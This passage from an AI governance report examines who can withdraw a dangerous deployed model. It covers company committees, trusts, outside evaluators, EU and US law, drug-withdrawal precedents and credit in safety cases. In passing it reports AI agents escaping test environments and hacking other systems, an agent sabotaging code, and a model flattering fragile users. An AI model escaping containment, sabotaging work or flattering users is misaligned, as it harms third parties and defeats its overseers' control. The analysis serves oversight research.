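| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Wide on paper | Expert members, no known staff | Can halt releases; unclear for models in service | Partial | No published procedure |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly through the company | Mostly governance and security | None, but it elects most directors | Strong for trustees, weaker for directors | No published procedure for withdrawals |
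| Evaluators embedded in companies | Strong, but depends on the company's consent | Strong | None | Partial | They publish findings, with some redactions |
| European Commission | Can demand it by law | Can appoint outside experts | Yes, within the EU | Strong | Hearings and court review |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Depended on a tip from Amazon | Had its own testing centre, but its role in the order is unclear | Yes, on disputed legal grounds | Strong | Poor |

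### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. It gained more authority in September 2024, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that authority a year later, when OpenAI restructured.

They had a say because a charity controls OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's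 risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

That last rule is unusually strong. In the worked example, where withdrawal costs the company $300 million, it would forbid directors to count that sum as a loss to stockholders, but they could still count harm to users who depend on the model.

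The committee's power to withdraw a model already in service is less clear. The memorandum lets it require "mitigation measures" up to and including halting a release. A lawyer could argue either that withdrawal is a mitigation measure or that halting a release is the most the committee can demand. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but leaving an old model running may not count as an action that needs approval.

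GPT-4o would have been an early test, because California's memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, the day before Altman told customers that OpenAI had no plans to remove the model. If GPT-4o's effect on fragile users counted as a safety issue, the directors should have given no weight to stockholders' interest in keeping its subscribers. It is not known whether it counted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a project by staff of two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly defined "safety and security" for this purpose. There is also no public account of the committee discussing GPT-4o.

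The committee has used its power to delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the delays Kolter described were to models that had no customers yet, and he did not say when or why they happened.

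The Foundation is only partly protected from the commercial cost of a withdrawal. At the time of the restructuring it received a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain puts the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a withdrawal cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose almost $20 billion that it could have given away, and its directors could sincerely see that as a loss to the public. Most of them also sit on the company's board, and two who joined in 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, so they might have to vote on withdrawing a model that their own company uses.

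Access to evidence is harder to judge from outside. Kolter is entitled to attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors, but the directors themselves may not hear about a problem in time. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had its own staff.

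In September, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. That appears to satisfy a condition, reported in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year at least two Foundation directors must not sit on the company's board.

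Christiano has shown some independence of mind. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee's record is hard to assess by that standard because so little of it is public.

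A committee without staff also depends on employees who are willing to bring it bad news. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter to the committee that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment teams. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The letter gives one side of a disputed case, but if they are right about the effect of their dismissal, the committee could keep all its formal powers and still learn about a dangerous model too late.

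### The board that removed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board legally controlled the business and did not need investors' approval when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and the board reinstated him within days. The directors most concerned with safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2026).

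The board could dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff. According to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms, a former employee later testified that she had seen Altman's return as the best way to keep the company from falling apart. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they owned equity whose value depended on the company surviving.

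Altman's dismissal was not a safety withdrawal. Safety was reportedly one of the board's reasons, according to Fortune, and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that they had not trusted Altman to be honest with them. The board also explained its decision badly at the time, saying publicly only that he had not been consistently candid. Staff who heard no better reason may have resisted because the decision looked arbitrary, and the board might have kept more support if it had published its evidence.

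Employees would also find the withdrawal of one model much easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive, so a mass resignation seems unlikely. But directors may remember what happened to their predecessors and avoid provoking a fight. The attorneys general have made that outcome somewhat harder to repeat. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change that removes its sole right to appoint the company's directors, and only a joint written agreement can end the memorandum. However, the attorneys general cannot make engineers stay, and the memorandum does not protect a director who orders an unpopular withdrawal.

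### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they should not lose money if its revenue falls.

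Anthropic's trustees cannot order a withdrawal. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy under the filing. If executives insisted on keeping a dangerous model available, the trustees would have to persuade the board to intervene, or replace enough directors and wait for the new ones to act. That might work against a harm that builds over months, as GPT-4o's did, but it would be too slow if a model were helping somebody plan an attack.

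The directors whom the trust elects serve a public benefit corporation, so they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public's. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter, because its directors must not consider stockholders' interests.

Anthropic's seven founders can check the trust. Through a company they jointly own, they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised a similar concern about the rules before the public offering, arguing that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

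This arrangement does protect Anthropic's decisions from ordinary investors, who cannot outvote the founders. That could matter because *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (The Irish Times, 2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burned billions of dollars. But the arrangement leaves much of the control with people who have a great deal to lose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the personal incentive but does not remove it.

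The trust may also lack the expertise to overrule Anthropic's engineers. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a global health organisation, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can now request outside reviews of risk reports, which could make up for their lack of expertise.

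### Evaluators who can report but not order

Companies have recently let outside experts see much more of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

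These evaluators do well on the first two tests because they know how to evaluate models and can see material that a company would never publish. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It then assessed the redactions in the public version and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on secret evidence. Readers could therefore learn something about the quality of evidence they were not allowed to see.

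The comparison with bank examiners is incomplete, because they work for a regulator that can act on their findings and METR has no such authority behind it. If METR's staff concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model, they could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public, but the company would still decide whether to withdraw it. Anthropic also chose to let the evaluators in, and no law obliges it to renew the arrangement.

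Their reports could still make a difference. An executive who keeps a model available after a written warning from METR would find it harder to claim ignorance in court. An authority with legal power but few technical staff could also rely on the evaluators' findings, if the law required companies to give the evaluators access and let them report directly to that authority.

### What the European Commission can do

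The European Union's AI Act already covers models in service, and it gave the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these tests it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can then request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

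The process gives developers a fair hearing. Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company, and it can accept binding promises instead. Courts can review its fines. These steps take time, and the Act sets no precise test for when a model has become too dangerous to remain available. A developer would probably dispute the evidence at every stage.

The penalty may also be too small for a company that is growing very quickly. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. If Anthropic's 2025 revenue was four times its third-quarter revenue, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $170 million, while an 18-day suspension of a flagship model would put roughly $1 billion at risk. A fine imposed in 2027 could be much larger, because 3% of Anthropic's revenue in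 the third quarter of 2026 alone is more than $500 million.

A company that openly defied the Commission would risk its reputation and its future in a large market, as well as a fine. But the order would apply only in the EU. OpenAI or Anthropic could withdraw a model there and leave it running in the United States, where it could still help someone attack a European target.

By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such tests as research. Even if the Commission wins that argument, the case would concern how companies test models, so it would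 reveal little about whether the Commission would take a popular product away from its users.

### Who would have to prove what in the United States?

American proposals from autumn 2026 assign the burden of proof very differently. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later admitted that the wording of this provision was imprecise.

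Going to court would prevent the kind of unexplained order that Anthropic received in June, but the standard of proof is a problem. A judge might reasonably refuse to call a 20% chance of disaster an imminent risk, though in the worked example withdrawal is worthwhile for everyone combined once the chance is slightly over 5%. A harm that builds slowly, such as GPT-4o's effect on some users, would almost certainly not count as an imminent risk.

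Amodei proposed a somewhat different approach the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would have to produce much of the evidence before any dispute began, so the government would not have to start from a tip-off. But the power to block training applies to future models and would not by itself let anyone withdraw a model that customers already use.

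Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain listed "precursor" traits. The government would need to show that a model had a forbidden trait, but not that it was likely to cause a disaster. This would avoid most of the argument about risk and make enforcement easier, but it could ban many harmless products. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use.

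A law on withdrawing AI models could set different burdens of proof for the government and the developer at different stages. The government might need only credible evidence of serious danger to suspend a model for a short time. The developer would then have to show why the model should return, because the developer has the best access to the evidence. The government would need a stronger case to make the ban permanent. None of these three proposals is designed around that sequence.

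### Do medicine regulators hold firm?

Drug regulators have faced protesters who wanted a product back and believed that they would suffer without it. Three American cases turned out differently.

| Medicine | Why it came off the market or lost approval | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lotronex, for irritable bowel syndrome | Bowel damage and severe constipation, some cases fatal (2000) | Returned with restrictions in 2002 after patients campaigned |
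| Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis | A rare and often fatal brain infection (2005) | Returned in 2006 with a compulsory monitoring programme |
| Avastin, for breast cancer | Later trials did not confirm enough benefit to justify the risks (2011) | The US approval for breast cancer stayed revoked, despite protests |

Lotronex is the most worrying case. Its manufacturer withdrew it in November 2000, nine months after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. By then the agency had reviewed 70 cases of serious complications, three of them fatal. Patients whom the drug had greatly helped organised a campaign for its return, and many wrote to the agency. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it back on the market for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. Patients and doctors had to sign an agreement about the risks, but doctors could certify their own competence to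 prescribe it.

Critics thought the agency had given in. The journalist Ray Moynihan summed up the dispute in the title of a 2002 article in the British Medical Journal, *Alosetron: a case study in regulatory capture, or a victory for patients' rights?* (alosetron is the drug's generic name). Both descriptions are partly true. The campaign almost certainly affected the timing, and the manufacturer wanted its product back. But the patients also supplied evidence about how disabling the illness was, which the agency needed to weigh the drug's benefits. The drug returned for a much smaller group of patients, at a lower starting dose.

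Tysabri is a clearer example of sound reconsideration. Its makers suspended it in February 2005, three months after approval, when patients in trials developed a brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy. *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Yousry et al., 2006) examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug, found no cases beyond the three already known, and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. The drug had reduced relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial. Patients asked for it back, and expert advisers agreed. The FDA allowed its return in June 2006 but required everyone who prescribed, infused or received it to register, and required doctors to check patients regularly for signs of infection.

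The agency resisted pressure from patients over Avastin. In 2008 it had provisionally approved the drug for advanced breast cancer because an early trial suggested that Avastin delayed the disease's growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer. At a public hearing in June 2011, women who believed that Avastin was keeping them alive pleaded with the agency to keep the approval. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked it that November, 16 months after expert advisers had recommended doing so. The decision was easier than a full withdrawal because Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer if someone paid for it.

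One can tell whether an authority gave in or reconsidered by looking at what changed between the withdrawal and the return. Before Tysabri returned, researchers had measured its risk and the FDA had added monitoring. Before Lotronex returned, the FDA had narrowed its use, but critics could fairly argue that the safeguards were too weak. GPT-4o returned in August 2025 with no new evidence or safeguard. An authority following the Tysabri example might have allowed it back for a limited time, for adults who registered and accepted monitoring. Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new, tested classifier, which was closer to the Tysabri example.

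Looking at medicines more widely, withdrawal has often been slow. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median delay between the first report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and delays did not consistently shorten over time. In 72% of cases the supporting evidence was anecdotal reports, so regulators and companies sometimes acted without waiting for conclusive trials. Only 43 of the medicines, about 9%, were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

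Onakpoya and colleagues studied only medicines that somebody had withdrawn. They could not count harmful ones that stayed on sale because patients or companies objected, so their review cannot show how often regulators resist pressure. It does show how much decisions about the same product can vary between countries. That variation could be more serious for AI, because people can often use a hosted model from another country within seconds.

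Medicine regulators also start from a stronger position than any AI authority would. A company must usually prove that a medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it, so regulators begin with data from controlled trials. A useful drug is also still useful after a 16-month suspension, whereas a leading AI model may be obsolete by then. A slow inquiry could therefore amount to a permanent ban if the model is suspended in the meantime, or leave a dangerous model in use for its entire commercial life if it is not.

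### Objections to an outside authority

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. An AI authority would be vulnerable to it because most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that make them, or hope to. According to Axios, David Sacks also used the phrase "regulatory capture" to criticize Amodei's November proposal. The fear in that case is that established companies would welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors could not afford them.

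That objection applies more strongly to a licence to build models than to a power to withdraw them after evidence of harm. A withdrawal power could cover all developers and need not cost them much until a problem appears. Companies could still capture the authority and make it lenient. Limiting staff moves between the authority and the companies would help, as would letting independent evaluators publish their disagreements with its decisions. If the authority had to publish its evidence, outsiders could detect capture more easily than they could detect a bad decision made privately by a company.

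Avastin's 16 months and the Commission's many procedural steps show that slowness is a problem. An authority could avoid much of the delay by suspending a model first and holding the full hearing afterwards. For example, it might order a 14-day suspension on credible evidence, which would lapse unless the authority published a fuller case within that time. On the earlier assumption that a flagship brings in about $55 million a day, this would put $770 million of revenue at risk. Because a mistaken warning could cost a developer that much, the power would need a suitably high standard of evidence, and developers should be able to appeal within days.

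Political misuse is the most serious objection in the United States after the June order. Separating the technical finding from the order to suspend a model would make misuse harder. Experts with fixed terms could publish whether a model had met a known standard, and officials would need that finding before acting. Judges could check whether the government had followed it. These protections would not stop every abuse. They also would not help if officials refused to suspend a dangerous model, unless the law let someone else, such as a state attorney general, ask a court to intervene.

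An authority might also be too cautious. The public will blame it for a disaster it failed to stop, but people rarely notice the benefits they missed because a product was unavailable. Patients missed such benefits when they went without Tysabri for over a year. In the worked example, an authority that withdrew the model over a 1% chance of disaster would impose a $300 million loss to prevent an expected $58 million of harm.

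The company's mistake in the other direction is larger, because keeping the model at a 30% chance of disaster would expose everyone to an expected loss of $1.74 billion. If users' losses were counted too, withdrawal would be worthwhile only at a higher level of risk, and users can best describe those losses. An authority could hear from them, as the FDA heard from patients, and could let some keep restricted access where the risk is low enough.

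## How much credit should a safety case give to a promise to withdraw?

A safety case should give no credit to a developer's unsupported promise to withdraw a dangerous model, meaning that it should not count the promise as reducing risk. It could give some credit to withdrawal arrangements that the developer has tested. Too much credit is dangerous because the developer can use it to justify releasing a riskier model, but a developer that can never earn credit has less reason to prepare for a withdrawal.

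### A calculation with invented numbers

A promise to withdraw a model reduces harm only if the developer detects the problem, decides to withdraw the model, carries out that decision and keeps the model withdrawn. Even then, withdrawal cannot undo harm that has already happened. To estimate the overall reduction in harm, one can multiply the probabilities of these four steps by the share of the harm that a timely withdrawal would prevent.

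The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the developer has a 0.8 probability of detecting the problem in time and, once it has decided to act, a 0.99 probability of carrying out the withdrawal. Suppose also that a timely withdrawal prevents 70% of the harm.

| Commitment | Chance of deciding to withdraw | Chance that the withdrawal holds | Reduction in expected harm |
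|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.8 | About 22% |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.98 | About 52% |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | About 55% |

For the weak commitment, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.22. Strengthening the commitment adds 30 percentage points, while a flawless off switch would add only about 0.2 percentage points. Even a perfect commitment leaves 45% of the harm, because the developer misses a fifth of the problems and acts too late to prevent some of the damage from the rest.

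In the calculation, a reversal cancels the whole benefit of withdrawal. This understates the benefit when harm builds up steadily, because a model that is offline for a month harms nobody during that month. If a reversed withdrawal still achieved a quarter of the benefit, the weak commitment would reduce harm by 24% instead of 22%.

The 70% could easily be too high for some harms. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company, RobotCorp, that uses an AI agent to write code for its products. If the company catches the agent sabotaging the code, it can suspend the agent and pull its recent work from every build. These steps don't affect robots already sold with the agent's code, so RobotCorp also relies on physical limits built into the robots.

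Suppose a developer may release a model only if its expected harm, after all safeguards, is at most 10 units a year. If the safety case credits withdrawal with a 52% reduction, the developer can release a model that would otherwise cause almost 21 units. If the true reduction is 22%, the model will cause about 16 units, about 60% over the limit.

### When the steps fail together

The calculation assumes that a decision to withdraw is equally likely for every model. In practice, a widely used model can do more harm than a niche one and is harder to withdraw, because more people and more revenue depend on it.

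Suppose a developer has two models that are equally likely to turn out dangerous. The niche model would cause 10 units of harm, and the developer would decide to withdraw it nine times out of ten. The flagship would cause 90 units, and the developer would decide to withdraw it one time in ten. The average chance of a decision to withdraw is 0.5, so the simple calculation, with the other inputs for the weak commitment, again gives a 22% reduction. Weighting by harm lowers the chance to 0.18 and the reduction to about 8%, because most of the harm comes from the flagship.

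Reluctance to lose a model can undermine the detection of problems as well as the decision to withdraw it. A company that fears losing its flagship model may spend less on monitoring, or ask for one more test before it accepts that an alarm is real.

Commercial pressure may also weaken the other safeguards that the safety case relies on. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the protections add nothing. The paper lists unwillingness to spend money or accept a less capable product for the sake of safety as one shared cause of failure. It compares ways to make AI systems safe through training and design, but the same unwillingness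 could undermine a withdrawal, which may require a company to give up its best product.

For example, suppose a model's filters fail 10% of the time and withdrawal fails 30% of the time. If these failures are independent, both happen 3% of the time. If cost-cutting causes half of the filter failures, and a company that cuts costs this way never withdraws its model, both happen 6.5% of the time.

A further problem is that each claim in a long chain has to be very well supported. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks whose conclusion depended on all seven of its components. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, and they expected such figures to be very hard to justify where they depend on judgements about the future. What a company's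 executives would do in a crisis is a judgement of that kind. Barrett and colleagues still found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case.

### What a short record can prove

A developer could try to replace the invented probabilities with its own record. Suppose it has faced three comparable decisions and withdrawn the model each time. At the 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, because a developer that fails that often would still succeed three times in a row by luck about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

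To show that its failure rate is below 10%, the developer would need 29 successes in a row, or 46 cases if one of them failed. To show a rate below 1%, it would need 299 successes in a row.

The 63% is the highest failure rate still plausible after three successes, and a best guess would be lower. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure next time at one in five, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. But a safety case has to convince people who would bear the risk if that guess were wrong, so its authors have good reason to use the pessimistic figure.

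Both estimates assume that the cases are alike. Counting every AI product that a company pulled after an outcry gives a run of successes from Tay in 2016 to Meta's image feature in 2026, but few people depended on those products. The better-known cases involving leading models have other problems. OpenAI did not present GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 as a safety measure, and by February 2026 few people still chose the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government order.

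A truly comparable case would be a developer withdrawing its best-selling model on its own judgement because it thought the model dangerous. There seems to be no public example, so the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Companies that made such a withdrawal but presented it as a routine retirement cannot expect credit for it.

Even a longer record would lose value over time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failures may not reliably predict future risks when AI is advancing rapidly. The cost of withdrawal also changes, so a company that once gave up a model earning $1 million a day has not shown that it would give up one earning $55 million a day.

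### How chemical plants count human action

Engineers who try to prevent explosions and toxic leaks also have to decide how far they can trust a person to act in time. They measure a safeguard's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) suggests using methods from this kind of safety engineering for AI.

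One such method is layers of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once every ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. An accident will then happen about once in 10,000 years.

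According to *LOPA and Human Reliability*, engineers can count a layer of protection only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem. It must also be able to prevent the accident, kept in working order, and proven to be as reliable as claimed. Some companies give human action no credit at all.

Companies that do give credit for a human response usually assume it has a failure probability of 0.1. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, treat this as the most credit a human response can earn as an independent protection layer (IPL), and give none if the calculated probability is above 0.1. By that standard, even the strong commitment in the earlier calculation would earn no credit, because its four steps all succeed about 74% of the time and the withdrawal therefore fails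 about 26% of the time.

The independence rule is especially hard for AI developers to meet. If an operator's mistake starts an accident, engineers are not allowed to count on the same operator to stop it, because the fatigue, overload or ignorance behind the mistake may persist. At an AI company, the executives who approve a release usually also decide whether to withdraw the model, and they still face the commercial pressure that favoured the release. On a strict reading, their decision would earn no credit. A developer could reply that releasing a model with a danger nobody could have found is not a mistake. That is fair for some harms, but not for the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released after some of its staff had objected.

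Under another rule, Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a new kind of fault. They expect a written guide for each alarm, and training for everyone who might have to respond to it. This excludes unforeseen harms, which are the reason withdrawal appeals to people writing safety cases.

The condition on timing is easier to meet. Bridges and colleagues usually want the time allowed for a response to be at most half the time between the first sign of trouble and the accident. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would meet this condition, since it has one month to act out of three. But reviewers may assume the standard 0.1 without further evidence only if the response has explicit criteria and does not involve several people. A withdrawal involves many people, and developers' frameworks rarely set explicit criteria for one, so a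 developer would have to calculate its own figure or collect test data.

Practice matters a great deal in that calculation. Under the formula that Bridges and colleagues use, a response practised once a year starts with a failure probability of about 2%, and one practised once a decade starts at about 9%. Doubling both figures because the task needs several people, and again for high stress, raises them to about 9% and 35%, so only the response practised every year would qualify for credit.

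Bridges and colleagues also report that in 98 drills at three companies, operators responded to 12 different alarms without a failure. No alarm had more than 12 drills, and 12 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Pooling the drills gives much stronger evidence, because 98 successes put the rate below about 3%. Bridges and colleagues consider pooling reasonable for similar people doing similar tasks.

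AI developers could pool rehearsals in the same way to show that they can switch off a model quickly. But no company loses customers in a rehearsal, so even a hundred successful ones would be weak evidence that executives would choose to switch off a flagship model.

### A multiplier for conflicting objectives

Bridges and colleagues adjust for factors such as stress, fatigue and poor procedures, but not for commercial incentives. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), first proposed in 1985, comes closer to covering them. An analyst chooses a basic failure probability for the type of task, then raises it for any of 38 conditions that make errors more likely, including a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives.

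In the original method, this conflict multiplies the chance of failure by up to 2.5. If the conflict is half as strong as it could be, the analyst applies half of the increase and multiplies by 1.75. A team with an assumed 10% chance of failing to act without the conflict would have a 17.5% chance with the conflict at half strength and a 25% chance at full strength.

Little research supports the multiplier. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) updated the method after a review of about 25,000 papers and other sources. It kept the original figure but noted that nobody had studied this condition systematically, although people in commercial work would recognise the temptation of a quick fix.

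HEART is also designed for errors, such as misreading a display. Executives who study the evidence and keep a profitable model available have not made that kind of error, so a multiplier of 2.5 could greatly understate the effect of the incentive. Two other conditions that might apply to a first withdrawal of a flagship model have larger multipliers, up to 17 for an unfamiliar task and about 11 for time pressure. With all three conditions at full strength, a starting failure probability of 1% would rise above 100%. HEART is therefore more useful here for identifying conditions that a developer should fix by rehearsing withdrawal and deciding the criteria in advance than for estimating the probability of failure.

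### When the whole company drifts

These methods focus on people performing a task, but an entire company can gradually stop treating a danger as a danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Normalisation of deviance means that people come to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed it. Engineers had seen eroded seals on earlier shuttle flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before *Challenger* launched, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove the launch was unsafe.

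The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe, unlike the profit-seeking executives in the earlier worked example. A fine for breaking a promise might deter executives who are weighing costs, but it would do little to stop managers who no longer notice the danger. Drift can also make a company's record misleading. A developer that has dismissed several alarms without a disaster may look reliable while becoming less likely to act on the next one. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster.

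Much of the work on AI safety cases has paid little attention to the organisation around the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises an earlier research agenda for implying that evidence about organisational culture matters only for less capable systems, and argues that more capable and opaque systems may need a safe organisation even more. It also warns against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A promise to withdraw comes close to paper safety if the only evidence for it is the company's own policy.

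Published policies also leave it unclear who may restrict an AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines public documents from several developers to describe how a typical company controls the AI agents it uses internally. In this description, someone has the authority to expand a deployment but nobody has the authority to reduce it, and no named person or body is responsible for pausing or restricting the system. Companies may have assigned these duties privately, but an outside reviewer cannot give credit for undisclosed arrangements.

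*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 8 of 12 companies at 10% or lower for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because its framework mentions regular safety drills. The scores are based on the companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions against treating safety culture as a component to add to a system, because the culture's elements are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". A company where staff can safely report bad news is probably more likely to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can say how much more likely.

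### Three policies on credit

The most cautious policy would give withdrawal no credit. The developer would have to show that its model was safe enough even if nobody withdrew it, and withdrawal would be only a backup. This avoids relying on doubtful numbers, and it follows the chemical companies that give human action no credit. But a developer would gain nothing in its safety case by preparing to withdraw a model, so it might spend the money on something else. The policy could also be hard to apply to general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their dangers.

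Under a second policy, a reviewer would give partial credit for arrangements that the developer has demonstrated. The reviewer could require more demanding preparation before giving more credit, much as engineers use more rigorous methods to build software that must be more reliable. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* explains that they do this because software does not wear out at random as hardware does. But preparation mainly shows that a developer is able to withdraw a model. A developer with excellent drills might claim the 52% reduction even if its executives would choose to withdraw the model only half the time.

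A third policy would give credit only for automatic restrictions, such as software that blocks a function when a monitor detects an attack. Nobody has to decide during the crisis whether to give up revenue, and the developer can test the restriction repeatedly. But the software may detect only the dangers it was designed to detect. Suppose it detects problems with probability 0.4, half the earlier figure, and then restricts the model 99% of the time. If the other inputs match those for the weak commitment, expected harm falls by about 22%, no more than with a decision that could go either way.

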